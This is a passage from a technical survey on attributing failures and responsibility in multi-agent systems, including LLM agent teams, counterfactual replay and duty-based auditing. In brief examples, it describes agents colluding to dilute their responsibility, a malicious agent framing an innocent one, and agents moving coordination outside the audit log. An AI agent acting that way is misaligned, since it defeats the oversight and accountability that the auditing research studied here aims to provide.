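The definition leads to a measure of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's degree, adapted to agents, is $m/k$, where *k* counts all the actions in *A* and *W*, and *m* counts the agent's own actions in *A*. The persistent assassin then has degree 1/2, whereas one who would have given up after the first chance has degree 1. To stop agents from benefiting in this way, Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingency actions out of the count and average over causes:

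$$\mathrm{dr}_i = \frac{\sum_c b_c\, m_c / k_c}{\sum_c b_c}, \qquad k_c = |A_c| + |W_c| - w_c$$

Here *c* ranges over the causes and their witnesses, $w_c$ counts the agent's actions in the contingency, and $b_c$ is a weight the analyst chooses. Both assassins now have degree 1.

The measure doesn't remove every such advantage, because a lying notary can still lower its degree by recruiting accomplices, as it could under Chockler and Halpern's degree. With equal weights, each of the three lying notaries belongs to two of the three pairs and has degree 1/3. If five notaries lie and the user requires three confirmations, each has degree 1/5.

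To see how often the definitions disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. For each game length from four to eight rounds, they examined 50 games that one team failed to win. In six-round games, that team takes 12 actions. In most of these games, the 2015 definition put at least two actions in a cause even though the agent's information state had changed, and the but-for test did this with at least three. Most games had at least 13 causes under the 2015 definition, and at least four of those causes included unnecessary actions once contingencies were counted. Correcting these faults changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50 to 112 percentage points in the most affected games, depending on the measure.

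The players followed simple hand-written rules, so the experiment compares definitions but doesn't show that the method works for learned policies. It also required knowing the policies and the noise, and searching through all alternative actions. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with choosing future actions rather than judging past ones. Its agents weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they might incur.

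### The decisive error

Teams of language-model agents divide a task among roles, such as a planner, a web searcher and a programmer, and their logs are mostly ordinary text. Who&When, a benchmark introduced in 2025, tests whether the agent and the step responsible for a failure can be identified from such logs. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks, each labelled with one decisive error.

Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let $\tilde\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that results when the analyst corrects step *i* and lets everything after it unfold. For a failed run, the decisive error is at step

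$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

and the agent that acted at that step is the one responsible. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, which is to take the earliest step that passes. A "correct" action takes the place of the missing norm. *ReCast* (2026) requires the correction to be feasible, and *DeFA* (2026) asks whether the agent could have taken a correct alternative at that point. Without this restriction, an analyst could blame an early step for failing to supply information that nobody had yet found.

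The original study tested language models as judges in three ways. The judge could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. In August 2026, *AUDITA* reported new scores for all three, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B, and for a method that also considers each agent's duties:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
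| Best results in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Repeated halving | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Duties and structure, without replay | 40.8% | 32.1% |

In later work, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raised step accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods in tests with six models. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained to find errors outperformed larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%. Neither gain can be added to the scores in the table, because the comparisons use different models and methods. These results also give little evidence about the newest language models. Still, even at 33.7%, the judge picks the wrong step in about two logs out of three. Wang and colleagues note that step accuracy in the original study fell with log length, from an average of about 15% at ten steps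 to almost zero near 100.

Many of these methods never carry out the correction described in the definition. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) and *DeFA*, a language model judges what would have happened. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the decisive error from the original request and the recorded run. This suits old logs, whose runs cannot be repeated, but the verdict is a prediction about a counterfactual trace.

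Other studies run the agents to produce better labels. *AgenTracer* uses counterfactual replay and deliberately inserted faults, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's training set contains about 2,500 failures. *Who&When Pro* replays the first part of a successful run and then inserts an error, producing 12,326 labelled failures. These labels are more reliable than a reader's judgment because the run succeeded without the inserted error. But since each failure has only one inserted error, the dataset cannot show how well a method handles several.

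### Two errors, either of which is enough

Suppose two agents fill in a customs form. One enters the wrong weight at step 3, and the other enters the wrong date at step 7. Customs rejects the form if either entry is wrong. Assume for now that an agent makes the same entry whenever the analyst runs it again.

If the analyst corrects the weight, the date is still wrong, and vice versa. Neither correction saves the form, so the run has no decisive error even though it contains two obvious ones. Earlier definitions do give an answer:

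| Definition | Result for the form |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | None |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Each error is a cause by itself |
| Halpern, 2015 | The two errors are a joint cause |
| Smallest sufficient causes in a trace | Each error |
| Smallest necessary causes in a trace | Both errors together |

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each error has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

*DCFA* extends the decisive error to cases in which no single correction is enough, by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. On the form, neither correction alone prevents the rejection, and the two steps tie if failure is measured by the number of wrong entries. The method also estimates a step's importance by correcting everything up to that step and leaving the rest of the log as recorded. The rejection would then disappear only when the corrections reached step 7, so the wrong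 date could seem to matter more than the wrong weight. Leaving the later steps unchanged can also produce impossible runs, as happened under the trace-based rules when an adversary sent a password it had never received.

The opposite case, where a failure requires both errors, causes a different problem. If customs rejected the form only when both entries were wrong, correcting either one would prevent the rejection. Both steps would qualify as decisive, but the definition would keep only the earlier one.

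Failures with joint causes may be common. *AUDITA* describes a team in which three agents solve school mathematics problems and a fourth combines their answers under a stated rule. Between 95 and 98% of the team's failures happened because a solver made an error and the fourth agent also broke its rule. A label that names only the solver omits the fourth agent, which should have prevented the damage.

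The *AUDITA* system applies the 2015 definition to agent logs. When either of two commands would have been sufficient on its own, it assigns each a degree of responsibility of 1/2. For the mathematics team, the system's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that named one culprit. The correct answers came from the same theory of responsibility that the system uses, so the gap mainly reflects the fact that naming one culprit cannot represent shared responsibility.

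### When a rerun goes differently

Real agents may not repeat their mistakes when rerun. If each agent in the customs example errs 30% of the time, independently, then an analyst who corrects the weight and reruns the second agent will get the right date 70% of the time. A single rerun could therefore make the wrong weight look decisive by chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by keeping the noise fixed, so the second agent repeats its mistake and the two errors are a joint cause.

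A language model's log is usually not enough to recover the noise inside the model, so *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) compares probabilities. For each step, the method keeps all earlier actions, draws a new action from the same model and lets the run continue, repeating this many times. This also redraws every later step, so an early step can seem important only because a later one went differently. Shah therefore chooses the point of commitment, which is the latest step at which a new draw still has a clear effect on the outcome.

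Shah also divides responsibility with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages how much keeping a recorded step raises the chance of failure, over all the orders in which the analyst could fix the steps. The following new calculation applies both methods to the form:

| | Either error is enough | Both errors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejection after redrawing from step 3 | 51% | 9% |
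| Chance of rejection after redrawing from step 7 | 100% | 30% |
| Point of commitment | Wrong weight, step 3 | Wrong date, step 7 |
| Shapley value of each error | 0.245 | 0.455 |

The point of commitment is a sensible way to identify when rejection became certain, but it gives only one step. The Shapley value credits both errors equally in each column, so the shares alone don't show whether one error would have been enough. Shah tested the methods only on artificial models with known causes. In one model that needed two errors, the estimated values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact 0.455.

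### How faithful are the replays?

Testing a suspected step requires the analyst to restore the situation in which the agent took it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured how well this works. They used 24 states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, and put a fixed program in place of the language model. They then compared each restored run with the original:

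| How they restored the state | Runs that differed, 5% tool failures | Runs that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed all earlier steps with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Loaded an identical snapshot with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Also restored the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots did not record how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers. Every restored copy started from the same wrong point in that sequence, so five copies always agreed with one another even when they differed from the original. An analyst who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that replay was working.

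The program kept retrying failed tools until they worked, so the final result never changed. Checking only whether the task succeeded would also have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does.

Language models add their own randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of four comparable calls gave the same answer, while all 34 did on a server they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, but such differences have a known cause. Servers process several requests together, which can change the rounding in their calculations even when the model has no deliberate randomness. The *AUDITA* system gets exact replays by running a fixed model on one request at a time. For hosted models, it repeats the test and reports a confidence interval.

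Several methods already test counterfactuals by executing them. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run, REFLECT inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation, and CausalFlow replaces a step and reruns the later ones where it can. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of them reports how often an unedited replay matches the original run, which an analyst needs to know before attributing a difference between runs to the edit.

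Even a perfect replay can measure the wrong effect. If an agent deletes a file by mistake and an analyst removes the deletion only from the history that the agent sees, the file is still missing, so the test measures the effect of remembering the deletion. To measure the effect of deleting the file, the analyst has to replay the run from a point before the deletion.

### Duties in place of norms

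Knowing which steps mattered doesn't show who did wrong. To assign blame, *AUDITA* requires someone to register duties for the agents, such as the rule for combining answers. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and its conduct was a cause. Blame therefore depends on norms again, though a duty may cover only part of what an agent does. Applying a different standard of duty to the same causal facts changed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases.

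Basing culpability on duties also protects agents from being framed. Suppose a malicious agent issues a harmful command only if it has received an innocent agent's routine message. The innocent agent is a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated incidents, such attacks always gave the innocent agent a degree of responsibility of 1, but the system never classified it as culpable because it had broken no duty. The user in the notary attack is in the same position.

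The audit can assess only messages that appear in its log. When agents moved 31% of their coordination outside the log, the audit missed 15.7% of the responsibility, although it did not assign any agent too much in 1,200 runs. It could not identify an agent whose part in the failure left no trace in the log.
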